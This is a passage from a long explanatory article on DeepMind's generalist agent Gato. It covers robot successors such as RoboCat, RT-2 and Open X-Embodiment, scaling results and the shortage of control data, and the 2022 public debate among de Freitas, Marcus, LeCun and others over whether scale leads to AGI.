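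Bousmalis and colleagues also specified RoboCat's task with a picture of the finished job, such as an apple in a bowl, instead of a demonstration as in Gato. A separate image network, trained beforehand, turns each camera image into 64 tokens. Unlike Gato, RoboCat is also trained to predict the image tokens five steps ahead, which improved its performance.

To test adaptation, Bousmalis and colleagues trained a restricted version only on building stacks, towers and pyramids. At first it failed every attempt to put a blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on the 500 demonstrations that DeepMind had used for Gato, it succeeded on 88% of attempts, compared with Gato's 60%. With 100 demonstrations it reached 82%. Its narrower training data cannot explain the whole difference, because it had also seen the test blocks in pretraining, which Gato had not, and it had the new image encoder and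 goal pictures. But it did not need Atari or web text to learn this task.

Variety within robotics did help. The full RoboCat did better than the restricted version, even on the latter's own tasks. Having learned to lift fruit and vegetables, it also adapted better to putting fruit into a bowl. RoboCat could also learn to control an arm it had not trained on before, a KUKA with a three-fingered hand, whose actions have twice as many dimensions as those of its other arms. It lifted a gear with this arm on 56% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and on 86% after 1,000.

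Other tasks remained difficult. On the real robot, RoboCat built a tower in 23% of attempts and an inverted pyramid in 17%. It fitted wooden shapes into matching holes in only 13%, even after 1,000 demonstrations. The general version of RoboCat stacked the blue object on the green one in 45% of attempts, compared with 88% for the copy fine-tuned for that task alone.

RoboCat also produced some of its own training data. Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned copies on a few hundred demonstrations of a new task, let the copies practise on the robots, and added the recordings to the training set for the next version. In a test with a smaller network, adding the recordings along with the demonstrations gave better results on all four tasks tried than adding the demonstrations alone. People still started and stopped the data collection, and no network learned while it was controlling a robot.

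### What web data and other robots added

RoboCat used little knowledge from outside robotics. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) instead built *RT-2* from models pretrained on web data. They wrote each robot action as a short string of numbers and trained the model to produce the right string from a camera image and an instruction. The robot data came from 13 machines that people had operated in an office kitchen over 17 months.

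On familiar tasks, RT-2 did no better than its predecessor RT-1, a network with 35 million parameters, and both succeeded on more than 90% of attempts. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 32%. RT-2 could also follow instructions that never appeared in the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. On these instructions, its best version succeeded on 60% of attempts, compared with 17% for RT-1.

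To measure what the web pretraining contributed, Brohan and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter version from random weights on the robot data. It averaged 9% under the new conditions, while the same network with pretraining reached 42%, or 44% when robot training also included web data. Without pretraining, the larger size didn't help, and the network did worse than even the much smaller RT-1, which had some ordinary image pretraining.

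RT-2 learned to recognise things from web data but acquired no new motions from it. It performed poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools and picking things up by the handle, which the kitchen recordings didn't cover well. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) tried to supply such skills with data from other robots. They combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into one collection of over a million recordings from 22 types of robot, and trained versions of RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine types of robot arm.

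One of their tests had Google's kitchen robot attempt skills that appeared only in recordings of a different robot, the WidowX arm. Another repeated the RT-2 test of how well the robot handled new objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Model | Training data | Skills recorded only on another robot | New objects, backgrounds and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion parameters | Web data and Google's robot | 27.3% | 62% |
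| 55 billion parameters | Web data and nine types of robot | 75.8% | 61% |
| 55 billion parameters | The same, without the WidowX dataset | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion parameters | Web pretraining, then nine types of robot | 48.7% | 47% |
| 5 billion parameters | Nine types of robot, no web pretraining | 0% | 1% |

Data from other robots nearly tripled the success rate on the borrowed skills but made no difference to how well the robot handled new objects. Most of the gain disappeared without the WidowX recordings, so the robot had learned these skills mostly from a machine with a different body. Without web pretraining, the network learned almost nothing that carried over to either test.

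Network size also mattered. On Google's robot, the small RT-1's success rate fell from 92% to 73% when O'Neill and colleagues trained it on all the robots' data, while the 55-billion-parameter model reached 91%. This fits gwern's suggestion that interference between tasks is a weakness of small networks, although the larger model had also been pretrained on web data. On five smaller datasets, where each laboratory had little data of its own, even the small network gained from the shared data, and its average success rate was 50% higher than that of the laboratories' own methods.

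These robots were much more alike than Gato's tasks, so transfer between them is a much smaller step than transfer from Pong to a robot arm. They were all arms, and O'Neill and colleagues converted their actions to the same seven numbers for the position, angle and grip of the hand. The researchers did not test robots with very different sensors or movements, or try the trained models on a type of robot that was missing from the data.

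By 2026, researchers were building on vision-language-action models like RT-2 rather than on Gato's approach of training everything from scratch. They were still trying to get such models to combine familiar skills and objects in new ways, which is the subject of *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026). *Spotter* (2026) uses one model to control the robot and a separate vision-language model to reflect on its behalf, abandoning Gato's principle of a single network for everything.

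## What happened as the model got bigger

Gato had to control a robot arm in real time, which kept DeepMind from making it much larger than 1.18 billion parameters. To study the effect of size, DeepMind trained two smaller versions and compared all three.

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers in each token's vector | Size relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 million | 8 | 768 | 1 |
| 364 million | 12 | 1,536 | 4.6 |
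| 1.18 billion (Gato) | 24 | 2,048 | 14.9 |

### What the curve shows

DeepMind plotted one score for each network during training, averaging the expert-normalised task scores within each domain and then averaging the domains. After the same number of training tokens, a larger network always scored higher than a smaller one, and *A Generalist Agent* calls the improvement significant.

Averaging by domain keeps DM Lab from dominating the curve the way it dominates the count of 450 tasks. If the curve covers the twelve domains for which DeepMind gave scores, a 12-point gain on Sokoban, a single task, raises the average by one point, as does a 12-point gain on all 254 DM Lab levels. But DeepMind published only this overall average for the two smaller networks, so readers can't tell whether size helped in every domain or mostly in a few.

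The comparison holds the amount of training data fixed, but not the amount of computation. The computation needed to process a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest network used about 15 times as much as the smallest. The curve can't show whether a smaller network would have caught up if DeepMind had trained it for longer, with as much computation as the largest.

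DeepMind called this a scaling-law analysis. A scaling law is normally a formula, often a power law, in which each doubling of size or data cuts the error by the same fraction. The paper gives no formula, and three model sizes would hardly be enough to establish one. It still concludes that performance "across all tasks including dialogue will increase with scale". The curve is weak support for that because it includes no dialogue score and shows an average, which can rise while some tasks get worse. It also covers only tasks that the networks had trained on, so it does not measure transfer.

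A simulated block-stacking experiment came closest to testing how size affects transfer. DeepMind fine-tuned all three networks on different numbers of episodes with the test shapes. The 79-million-parameter network did clearly worse than the other two. The 364-million-parameter network overfitted when it had only one episode, and its performance dropped. Overall, larger networks needed fewer episodes to adapt.

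DeepMind suggested that the extra capacity let the network use what it had learned from its diverse training data. The larger network may instead have learned more about stacking blocks, which was part of the pretraining data for all three networks. Separating the two explanations would require a 1.18-billion-parameter network pretrained only on stacking. DeepMind trained a stacking-only network with 364 million parameters, and it beat the network pretrained on all the data.

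### Specialists with the same design

DeepMind also trained two single-domain networks with Gato's design. The Atari specialist had the full 1.18 billion parameters and trained on the 51 standard games. It beat the average human on 44, compared with 23 for Gato. On the other seven, the experts whose recorded play it trained on were also below the human average.

The Meta-World specialist had only 79 million parameters. It learned all 50 of the benchmark's tasks, including the five that Gato's training left out, and succeeded on 96.6% of attempts. It reached 100% on eight tasks, and its worst result was 78.4%, on pushing an object around a wall. It succeeded on 96.4% of attempts at basketball, a task on which the open model JAT scored zero. Gato's 87.0% on Meta-World is a normalised score, so it is not directly comparable with the specialist's success rate. But the specialist worked under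 harder conditions, because Gato could read the simulator's physical state and had trained on an unlimited supply of task variations.

One reading is that training on many tasks hurt Gato's performance. The Atari specialist had the same number of parameters and learned from the same kind of recordings by the same method, so none of these explains why Gato fell short on 21 games. The remaining difference is that Gato had to divide its weights and training time among hundreds of other tasks as well.

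DeepMind's reading was that "scaling Gato may result in even better performance". If Gato lacked the capacity to learn Atari alongside everything else, a larger network would have more. Both readings could be true, since training on many tasks could hurt performance a lot in a small network and only a little in a large one. They differ on whether the harm would ever disappear, and DeepMind didn't train the larger generalist that could have settled this.

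Differences in practice, as well as capacity, could also explain the result. The standard Atari games made up 9.5% of Gato's training batches and all of the specialist's, so if both trained for the same number of steps, the specialist practised those games more than ten times as much. Gato had already gone through the recordings about 40 times, so extra practice may have added little, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of practice and capacity.

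Later evidence on whether larger generalists catch up with specialists is mixed. For the robot system RoboCat, Bousmalis and colleagues compared a 364-million-parameter version with the full 1.18-billion-parameter one on simulated tasks. The smaller version was about as good at stacking but much worse at building pyramids and towers, and on towers it did worse than networks trained on that task alone. The full version beat the single-task networks on the building tasks, although it was only three to six times their size and had to learn some 250 tasks. Here a larger generalist did close the gap, though all its tasks involved robot arms. On Atari, the much larger GEA still fell far short of its experts.

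### The shortage of control data

A larger Gato would also have needed more data, or at least more varied data. A language model can train on text that people have already written, but nobody had put together a collection of recorded actions on the scale of the web. DeepMind had to generate most of its own data by training an expert for each task and recording what the expert did. Modular RL alone took 1,140 training runs of 140 million steps each, or about 160 billion simulated steps.

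Gato had plenty of control data, most of which it never used, but too few different tasks. Each new kind of task needed a simulator and an expert for Gato to imitate, so a task that no expert could do provided no demonstrations.

Reed and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the paper's limitations section and offered several replies. Offline RL was becoming popular, and researchers were publishing larger and more diverse datasets for it. People already played thousands of online games, and a large collection of StarCraft II matches existed. Companies building self-driving cars recorded human drivers. Video sites such as YouTube and Twitch held huge amounts of gameplay footage, though it didn't record which buttons the players pressed.

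They also defended their own method, arguing that once a simulator and a strong agent exist, the agent can produce as much good data as anyone wants, whereas text from the web is often poor. This is a fair point about quality, but it does not reduce the work of training the first agent. *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains that RL usually stays within one game because someone has to modify the game so that the learner can read a reward from it, such as the score.

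The reply about video has held up well, at least for games. *Pixels to Play* describes how an earlier Minecraft agent learned from video. Researchers first trained a network on a small set of recordings with known actions to infer which action was taken between frames. They then used this network to label a much larger amount of online video, and trained the agent to imitate the labeled actions. *NitroGen* draws on 40,000 hours of gameplay video, spread unevenly across games. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each, and 91 have more than 100 hours each. Action role-playing games make up over a third of the total.

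Generating data with artificial players has improved too. *Game2Player* (2026) recorded games played by vision-language models and by policies written as code, and trained models with four and nine billion parameters on the recordings. On the PlayerBench benchmark, 190,000 examples from the vision-language players raised the smaller model's average progress through the games from 12.7% to 25.1%, while 1.37 million examples from the coded players raised it only to 17.3%. On another benchmark, GameWorld, the coded players' recordings gave the best results, probably because their precisely timed key presses carried over to other games. Sampling more often from recordings in which the player made more progress also helped, much as filtering did for Gato.

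### Forecasts about a larger Gato

Soon after the announcement, people discussing the paper online tried to predict what Gato could do if it were 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger (about 12 billion, 118 billion and 1.2 trillion parameters), with data that was larger and more diverse by the same factor. One forecaster was 80% confident that the tenfold version "wouldn't suck at the tasks", and cited Gato's image captions as an example of poor performance. They also gave a 50% chance that the thousandfold version could handle almost any problem within the scale of its training, perhaps after quick fine-tuning. Another participant thought that 10 or 100 times probably wouldn't be enough for something close to AGI, and gave a median estimate of about 1,000 times.

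The first forecaster was 95% sure that nobody would build the hundredfold version and 99.9% sure that nobody would build the thousandfold one, because producing it would be too difficult. They thought researchers would have to find another way to get training data.

DeepMind was publicly more optimistic. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, its co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called Gato DeepMind's most general agent so far. He said that it could be "scaled up massively" and that "we're in the middle of doing that". He also said scale was clearly necessary for AGI but perhaps not sufficient.

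As far as the public record shows, DeepMind never released a scaled-up Gato or a paper about one. RoboCat, the closest published successor, was no larger than Gato and had the same 1,024-token context. The remark to Fridman may have referred to work that DeepMind abandoned, kept private or absorbed into other models, but no published source shows which.

Gato co-author Oriol Vinyals said in 2022 that the model was hard to scale up because researchers did not know how to carry trained weights over into a larger network, so each bigger Gato would have to be trained from scratch. DeepMind's image-and-text model Flamingo had avoided this by freezing a language model with 70 billion parameters and adding about 10 billion new ones. Vinyals hoped that scale would produce useful connections between web text and Atari games, but said DeepMind hadn't quite seen this yet.

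Larger control networks did appear. The biggest version of Google's RT-2 was about 47 times the size of Gato, but it was pretrained on web data, and its control data came only from robots. The forecaster was therefore right that the field would turn to other sources of data. The predictions about what a Gato 1,000 times the size could do remain untested, because nobody is known to have built one.

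### Later scaling laws for control

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues later measured how control policies improve with size and data in more detail than DeepMind had. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) found that imitation learning follows the same types of power law as language modelling, including one that links the loss to the best model size. The coefficients depended heavily on the task, the architecture and how the data was turned into tokens. For a network like Gato, a single average over many domains could therefore hide a different law for each.

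*WorldToken* (2026) varied size and data together, which DeepMind had not done. It trained networks of five sizes on datasets of simulated robot demonstrations, the largest 58 times the size of the smallest. The error in predicting recorded actions fell approximately as

error ∝ D^(−β)

where D is the amount of data. The exponent β was 0.151 for the smallest network and about 0.21 for two of the larger ones. Across the full range of data, that cuts the error by about 46% for the smallest network (58^−0.151 = 0.54) and by 57% for the larger ones. Halving the error takes about 27 times as much data at the higher exponent and nearly 100 times as much at the lower one. Larger networks thus made better use of extra data, and success rates rose by 33 to 39 percentage points from the smallest dataset to the largest.

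The gains from size were less reliable. *WorldToken* suggests that a lack of varied behaviour in the data may limit these gains, because more demonstrations of the same behaviour help a large network copy the recorded actions more exactly but don't make it much better at the task. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews robot scaling laws, likewise reports that adding different objects and environments often helps more than repeating the same conditions.

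On real robots, most of the evidence is about data. This is because, according to *Mind to Hand* (2025), robot data is slow and expensive to collect and label, while the task or the starting pretrained model usually determines the network's size. The paper fitted a law that predicts loss from the amount of data at a fixed network size, and the predictions closely matched the measured values. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose steadily as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was broadly the same on three types of robot. This is good evidence that more robot data helps robots, but it doesn't show whether Atari or web pages would.

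Making the network larger can also hurt. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) trained networks of several sizes by imitation on nine tasks, such as tracking coloured dots and aligning images. Average performance peaked at 46.3% with a middle-sized network and fell to 36.1% with a larger one, even though the larger networks had a slightly lower training loss for the same computation. One possible cause is that they got better at predicting which type of action came next but worse at placing it precisely. In *Game2Player*, with the same training method, the nine-billion-parameter model scored higher than the four-billion-parameter one on PlayerBench (28.6% to 23.4%) but slightly lower on GameWorld (33.9% to 34.9%).

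Given these results, it is risky to use loss to predict how well a larger agent will act, as DeepMind had already found on its held-out tasks.

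## The public argument of May 2022

Most of this evidence did not exist in May 2022, when the argument about scaling Gato went public. It began on 13 May, the day after DeepMind's announcement, with an opinion piece by the technology journalist Tristan Greene. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), Greene wrote that Gato was possibly the most advanced system of its kind, and that this made him pessimistic. DeepMind had worked on AGI for more than a decade and OpenAI since 2015. In his view, both had arrived at much the same thing, and neither had solved the very first problem, "building an AI that can learn new things without training". Despite the "never" in his headline, he doubted only that AGI would arrive in our lifetimes.

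Greene compared Gato to "a video game console that can store 600 different games", as opposed to a single game that people can play in 600 ways, and described it as a set of narrow models "bundled neatly". That description is literally wrong, because Gato is a single model with one set of weights. Installing a new game on a console also doesn't improve the games already there, whereas pretraining on other domains did help a version of Gato's network learn cartpole. But transfer was weak overall, so the comparison is more accurate than the literal error suggests.

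Greene also quoted comments that Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, had made to TechCrunch. Cook said that writing text and controlling a robot sound very different to people, but that for the network the difference is like that between English and Python code. An outsider might therefore wrongly conclude that Gato could easily learn another fifty tasks. DeepMind's tests mostly support Cook's view. Gato sometimes learned a new task from a few demonstrations, but those tasks all used a simulator or robot already in its training data.

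### De Freitas's thread

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had overseen the Gato project from its beginning, answered on Twitter on 14 May. His thread, which Greene reproduced in a second article for The Next Web, opens with the words "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He then listed the remaining work. Models had to become bigger, safer, more computationally efficient and faster at producing output, and they needed smarter memory, more modalities and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The list ends with "on/offline", which most likely refers to learning from live practice as well as from recordings.

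Nearly every item corresponds to a limit DeepMind had run into with Gato. Controlling the robot arm limited Gato's size, because a larger network could not produce actions fast enough. Gato's memory was 1,024 tokens long, it learned only from recordings, and each new kind of control task needed an expert to generate the data. De Freitas named one candidate solution, S4, a network design for long sequences whose computation grows much more slowly with length than that of self-attention. So "scale" in the thread covers a research programme, some of which calls for new architectures.

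De Freitas made his main claim in the second tweet: "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." He added that research on these problems was needed and "philosophy about symbols" was not, since he saw symbols as tools that large networks can easily make and use. He closed by agreeing with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, with Sutton, whose lesson he called sweet rather than bitter, and with Geoffrey Hinton, from whom he said he had learned that lesson a decade earlier.

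De Freitas gave no argument for his confidence, but The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reconstructs a plausible one. Language models had improved as they grew, sometimes in leaps, and Gato also improved with size across its three versions. It had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so it had a lot of room to grow. This is a reason to expect a bigger Gato to be better at its tasks. Expecting AGI requires a further assumption, that whatever Gato lacked would also come with size or with the other items on the list.

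### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on deep learning alone, answered the thread in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the first issue of his newsletter. He complained that AI had once taken inspiration from the human mind but now used huge amounts of data "as a substitute for intelligence". He called this approach Alt Intelligence, and its dominant strand "Scaling-Über-Alles".

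Marcus granted that Gato could do things across modalities that no AI had done before, and that it might well be better than anything else available. He saw nothing wrong in principle with pursuing Alt Intelligence, and he admitted that his label for de Freitas's view was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. Later in the post, however, he treated de Freitas's thread as a pure statement of the scaling view and most of its list as technical tools for handling bigger datasets. He thought only "smarter memory" might owe something to cognitive psychology.

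#### Errors that no child would make

Marcus argued that GPT-3, Gato and the image-and-text model Flamingo all combined flashes of brilliance with "absolute discomprehension". He answered the usual reply that people make mistakes too by saying that the kind of mistake matters. He said that if one of his children routinely made errors like these, he would take the child to a neurologist.

In a follow-up essay for *Scientific American*, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus discussed three captions Gato produced for a photograph of a baseball pitcher who had just thrown the ball. One was right, another had a man throwing a ball at a pitcher, and the third described a batter and a catcher who were not in the picture. Marcus called these the system's top three guesses, but DeepMind had printed the first three captions without ranking them. That makes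 the result somewhat worse for Gato, since it suggests that such mistakes were common.

The mistakes were real, and they are a good reason not to trust such a system with anything important, which was one of Marcus's conclusions. They are weaker evidence about scaling, because anyone who believes in scaling expects a network with 1.18 billion parameters to make foolish mistakes. A type of error that stayed equally common as networks grew would count against scaling. Marcus did say that the errors remained as parameter counts rose from millions to trillions, but he gave no error rates, and the errors could have remained while becoming much rarer. He judged that scaling "hasn't worked yet", and he attributed to de Freitas the theory that it still might.

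#### A red cube on a blue cube

The next objection concerns compositionality, the way a phrase's meaning depends on how its parts fit together. "A red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube" use the same words but describe different scenes. Marcus reported that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could not reliably distinguish them, and that he, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson had found several similar failures. In his later essay, he added Imagen, a Google image generator from that May, which drew astronauts riding horses when asked for a horse riding an astronaut.

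This argument is better than the one about errors in general because it concerns a specific ability, and a system without that ability should fail on familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements. But Marcus also noted that an older model had done better than DALL-E 2 on the cubes, so the failure can't be a fixed property of neural networks, and at least part of it came from DALL-E 2's design. The comparison is also awkward for de Freitas, because the newer and generally more impressive system did worse on this task.

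The only physical task Gato learned was stacking a red block on a blue one. This is weak evidence about whether it could combine familiar concepts in new ways, because the colours never changed in its pretraining data. Gato learned to stack blue on green only after fine-tuning on new demonstrations, whereas a person who can stack red on blue needs only to be told the new colours.

Marcus used the cubes to answer de Freitas's remark about symbols, but the two men were using the word differently. De Freitas meant symbols as tools, such as words and numerals, which large networks do produce. Marcus has campaigned for symbol manipulation as part of a system's internal workings, meaning explicit operations on abstract variables that work the same way whatever values the variables take. A network can write fluent sentences about cubes and still lack such operations. The two did disagree about whether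 a network needs these operations built in or can learn something equivalent, but neither the thread nor the reply to it settled the question.

#### Success on some problems

Marcus's third argument was that solving a few problems with one strategy "in no way guarantees" that it will solve all problems. He thought it "sheer inductive folly" to expect otherwise, especially when the failures were the ones that Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker had described in separate 1988 articles.

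This argument is logically correct, and it is a good answer to "The Game is Over", a claim of near certainty. It is weaker against the milder view that scaling will probably work, which rested on regular curves over a wide range of sizes as well as on a list of successes. For control tasks in 2022, though, the curve was Gato's, which had three points. The argument also applies to Marcus himself, because neural networks' failure at something since 1988 did not guarantee that they would keep failing at it.

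He made a related objection to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which he called almost correct about the past and dubious about the future. He argued that nearly all the world's software still depended on knowledge that people had written into it. He cited Flash Fill, a feature that uses classical programming techniques to learn a task from a single example, and doubted that any pure deep-learning system could match it. Flash Fill is a fair counterexample to the idea that learning always needs a lot of data. Ordinary software is less relevant, because Sutton was writing about which methods succeed in AI research.

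### Doubts inside DeepMind and a list from Meta

Marcus ended by quoting Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation. Shanahan's position was narrower than Marcus's, since he denied that Gato was much evidence for the scaling hypothesis but left open whether the hypothesis was true. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind*, he also wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe" and was glad that the company was working in several directions. Of all the positions that month, his fits Gato's results best, because those on the four held-out tasks were mixed and DeepMind had not tested how a larger network would do on them.

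Greene's second article sided with Marcus. Nothing in the thread had changed his mind, and he now thought AGI was decades, perhaps centuries, away. He pointed out that Gato, GPT-3 and DALL-E all needed filters against bias and gave unreliable results, and he did not see how scaling would fix either problem.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, joined the debate on 17 May with a numbered list of what he called obvious facts, which *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces in full. He wrote that there is no such thing as AGI, because even humans are specialised, but that "Human Level AI" might be a useful goal and researchers were making some progress towards it. He argued that scaling up helped and was "necessary but not sufficient", since fundamental concepts were still missing. He thought some of these might be close, and named a more general form of self-supervised learning,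 in which a network learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. But nobody knew how many were needed, he wrote, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

LeCun then described four camps. Some researchers believed that a giant transformer trained on sequences of tokens was enough, a fair description of a scaled-up Gato. Others believed that rewards were enough, or that explicit symbol manipulation was necessary, and a few thought that gradient-based learning (adjusting weights step by step to reduce an error) had no part in the solution. LeCun sided with none of them. He argued that machines should learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and learn to predict the effects of their own actions. They should also cope with a world that is only partly predictable, plan by breaking a task into smaller ones, and make long-term predictions in terms of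 abstract features rather than raw data. He wanted all of this to be compatible with gradient-based learning.

Gato lacked most of this by design, since its training loss excluded observations. LeCun's list was a more specific criticism of Gato than Marcus's, because it named something DeepMind had left out and could have added. LeCun presented it as obvious that the missing parts would not emerge in a larger network trained to imitate, but his list offered no evidence for this. Choe agreed with most of the list but was not sure that gradient-based learning would be enough, and thought LeCun should have considered evolution and the role of the body.

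Marcus and LeCun agreed that scaling would not suffice but disagreed about the remedy. When LeCun repeated his doubts later in 2022, Marcus (2022) complained in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* that LeCun was restating Marcus's arguments without credit. Their arguments do overlap on scaling but on little else, since LeCun wanted networks to learn models of the world and, unlike Marcus, didn't think they needed explicit symbols.

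### How a tweet became a company's position

De Freitas had labelled his claim as an opinion. On 23 May *The Independent* ran *‘The Game is Over’* (Cuthbertson, 2022), with a headline stating that DeepMind "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI", which DeepMind had not said. The story also includes a reply by de Freitas that fits the headline badly. When the machine-learning researcher Alex Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person cannot tell the machine from a human, de Freitas answered "Far still." He also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face" and said that a lack of diversity worried him.

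Futurism's headline, *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the claim to Google, though Al-Sibai acknowledged further down that DeepMind had not gone so far. Al-Sibai also took the line about Sutskever being right as support for Sutskever's remark that some networks might be "slightly conscious". It is unclear from the thread what Sutskever was right about, and in context scaling is at least as likely. Sutskever has since expressed doubt about scale as well. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026), on John D. Cook's blog, quotes him as saying he did not think that a hundredfold increase would transform everything.

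In MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind’s New AI Model Misses What’s Actually Cool About It* (2022), Melissa Heikkilä asked other members of the Gato team about AGI. Jackie Kay compared predicting it to predicting the stock market. Scott Reed, who had led the project, did not repeat the claim its most senior author had made on Twitter. He said that most machine-learning people would "studiously avoid answering" and that he hoped AGI would be reached someday.

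Heikkilä considered Gato a small but significant advance that the hype had obscured. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn Go, chess and shogi, but it had to forget one game before learning the next, whereas Gato learned its tasks together. This contrast is accurate, but PopArt's shared network had already learned dozens of Atari games together.

Two of the people she interviewed objected to the hype for reasons that would hold even if de Freitas were right about scaling. Emmanuel Kahembwe, an AI and robotics researcher, argued that the hype leaves other important topics underfunded. Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds charitable AI projects, thought that talk of AGI distracts people from present problems that AI could help with.

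### The replies that followed that summer

In a June essay for Undark, Greene argued that an AGI must be able to obtain its own data. A robot with general intelligence would learn tennis by swinging a racket and getting a feel for the game, whereas deep-learning models only draw inferences from databases that people supply. He now estimated that AGI would arrive in the early to middle 2100s.

This criticism is right about Gato, which learned everything from recordings, but wrong about deep learning in general, because reinforcement learning agents collect their own data. DQN learned Atari games by playing them, as did the experts that Gato copied. No single network could yet do this across many kinds of task, and "on/offline" in de Freitas's list can be read as a promise to build one. Greene did acknowledge that de Freitas and his colleagues expected to need new algorithms and architectures.

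In *Scientific American*, Marcus wrote that human-level AI was "likely decades away". He also repeated the mistaken claim that Gato had "worked well on all the tasks DeepMind reported". On about a quarter of its simulated tasks, Gato had scored less than half of what the expert did. Marcus also objected that companies were publishing by press release and sidestepping peer review. Gato's paper was peer reviewed, but only months after the announcement.

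In *Scaling False Peaks*, published on 4 August, Henney (2022) compared the claim to a false summit, a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. Researchers in the 1950s thought that translating Russian would take little more than dictionary lookups and templates, and in the 1960s they set computer vision as a summer project for undergraduates. Henney also argued that growth usually requires a change of organising principle. A small business can run on spreadsheets, but it can't grow to the size of Amazon by making them bigger. These analogies show only that scaling sometimes stops working.

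More concretely, Henney suggested that progress might come from scaling down. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the first DALL-E 12 billion, the second 3.5 billion, and Gato 1.2 billion. But these systems did different jobs, and Gato was small because it had to respond quickly enough to control a robot arm in real time. Of Gato's three sizes, the largest performed best. Henney's argument about efficiency was stronger. People hear or read about a billion words in a lifetime, and a mosquito can learn to avoid a pesticide after one non-lethal exposure. He estimated that training GPT-3 took about 1 gigawatt-hour, a hundred times what a human brain uses in a lifetime.

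A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly made a different argument against scaling. GPT-3 had made basic factual errors about the United Methodist Church, for example about how often its general conference meets. The model's training text had probably contained most of the available facts, so more text of the same kind would not obviously help. The writer instead recommended training a general model further on specialised data. The Gato paper similarly proposed fine-tuning its general network for new tasks.

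### What the words meant

The participants often disagreed while using the same words for different things. The table gives what each of them had in mind.

| Speaker | The goal | What "scale" covers | Is scale enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas | AGI, with no definition | Size, safety, efficiency, speed, memory, modalities, data, ways of learning | Yes |
| Marcus | AI at least as good, resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence | Bigger models, more data and the tools to handle them | Not so far, and probably never |
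| LeCun | Human-level AI, which is also specialised | A larger network trained on more tokens | Necessary, but not sufficient |
| Greene | A machine that can learn anything a human can and obtain its own data | Larger databases and more parameters | No |
| Henney | Left open | More data, speed and tasks | Probably not |

People also disagreed about what "general" meant. Jacob Andreas of MIT told MIT Technology Review that Gato is a generalist because it can do many things, which is "a world apart" from a general AI that adapts to tasks unlike its training. Henney asked whether AGI is just AI for N tasks with a large enough N, and the O'Reilly writer wondered whether that would mean thousands or millions of tasks, and whether anyone could list them. Gato was clearly a step towards AGI if generality means doing many tasks, but the evidence that it could adapt to new ones was limited to four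 held-out tasks and a robot arm that learned to swap two colours.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear wording. No participant claimed that size alone would produce AGI, though some argued against that view. When LeCun said that AGI does not exist, he was objecting to the term. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a later talk in which he again called it a misnomer. Heikkilä listed him among researchers who question whether AGI "is even possible at all", but he had described human-level AI as a useful goal and said that the field was making progress towards it.

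*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) splits the scaling dispute into two questions, whether more computing power will continue to bring gains and whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. In 2022 the people arguing about Gato mostly disagreed about the second question. LeCun thought scaling was necessary, Marcus acknowledged both its "great successes" and some roadblocks, and only Henney clearly expected diminishing returns.

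The remaining disagreement, about which pieces were missing, is hard to pin down because the line between a scaling challenge and a new concept is vague. If DeepMind had changed Gato's loss so that the network also learned to predict observations, such as the next screen, De Freitas could have counted this as making better use of data. LeCun would probably have called it a first step at most, because he wanted predictions about abstract features, not pixels. If the change had worked, both could have cited the result as support. De Freitas's list was so broad that almost any advance within neural networks would fit it, and LeCun said that nobody knew how many concepts were missing, so neither man had named a result that would prove him wrong.

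The dispute about symbols is clearer. Marcus expected systems without explicit symbolic machinery to keep failing on new combinations of familiar things, whatever their size, while de Freitas expected large networks to succeed without it. Marcus's prediction can be tested on later systems.

### The claim in the paper

The Gato paper's conclusion is more modest than de Freitas's thread. Reed and colleagues concluded that by scaling up and iterating on "this same basic approach" they could build "a useful general-purpose agent". They allowed for new network architectures as well as better hardware. They mentioned AGI only when discussing safety, warning that AGI may become harder to keep safe with agents that operate in many bodies.

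The paper's forecast and de Freitas's claim differ in both goal and method. The paper could be right and de Freitas wrong, because a useful general-purpose agent could fall far short of human ability. De Freitas could also be right while the paper's forecast remained unproven, because the forecast concerns Gato's basic approach, while he allowed for new kinds of memory, data and learning. For example, AGI might arrive through a very different sort of large network that learned partly from its own practice. The press coverage treated the two as one claim, so Gato's results seemed to support de Freitas's thread. The results were evidence for the paper's forecast instead, though DeepMind had not defined "useful".

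## One agent or a bundle of policies?

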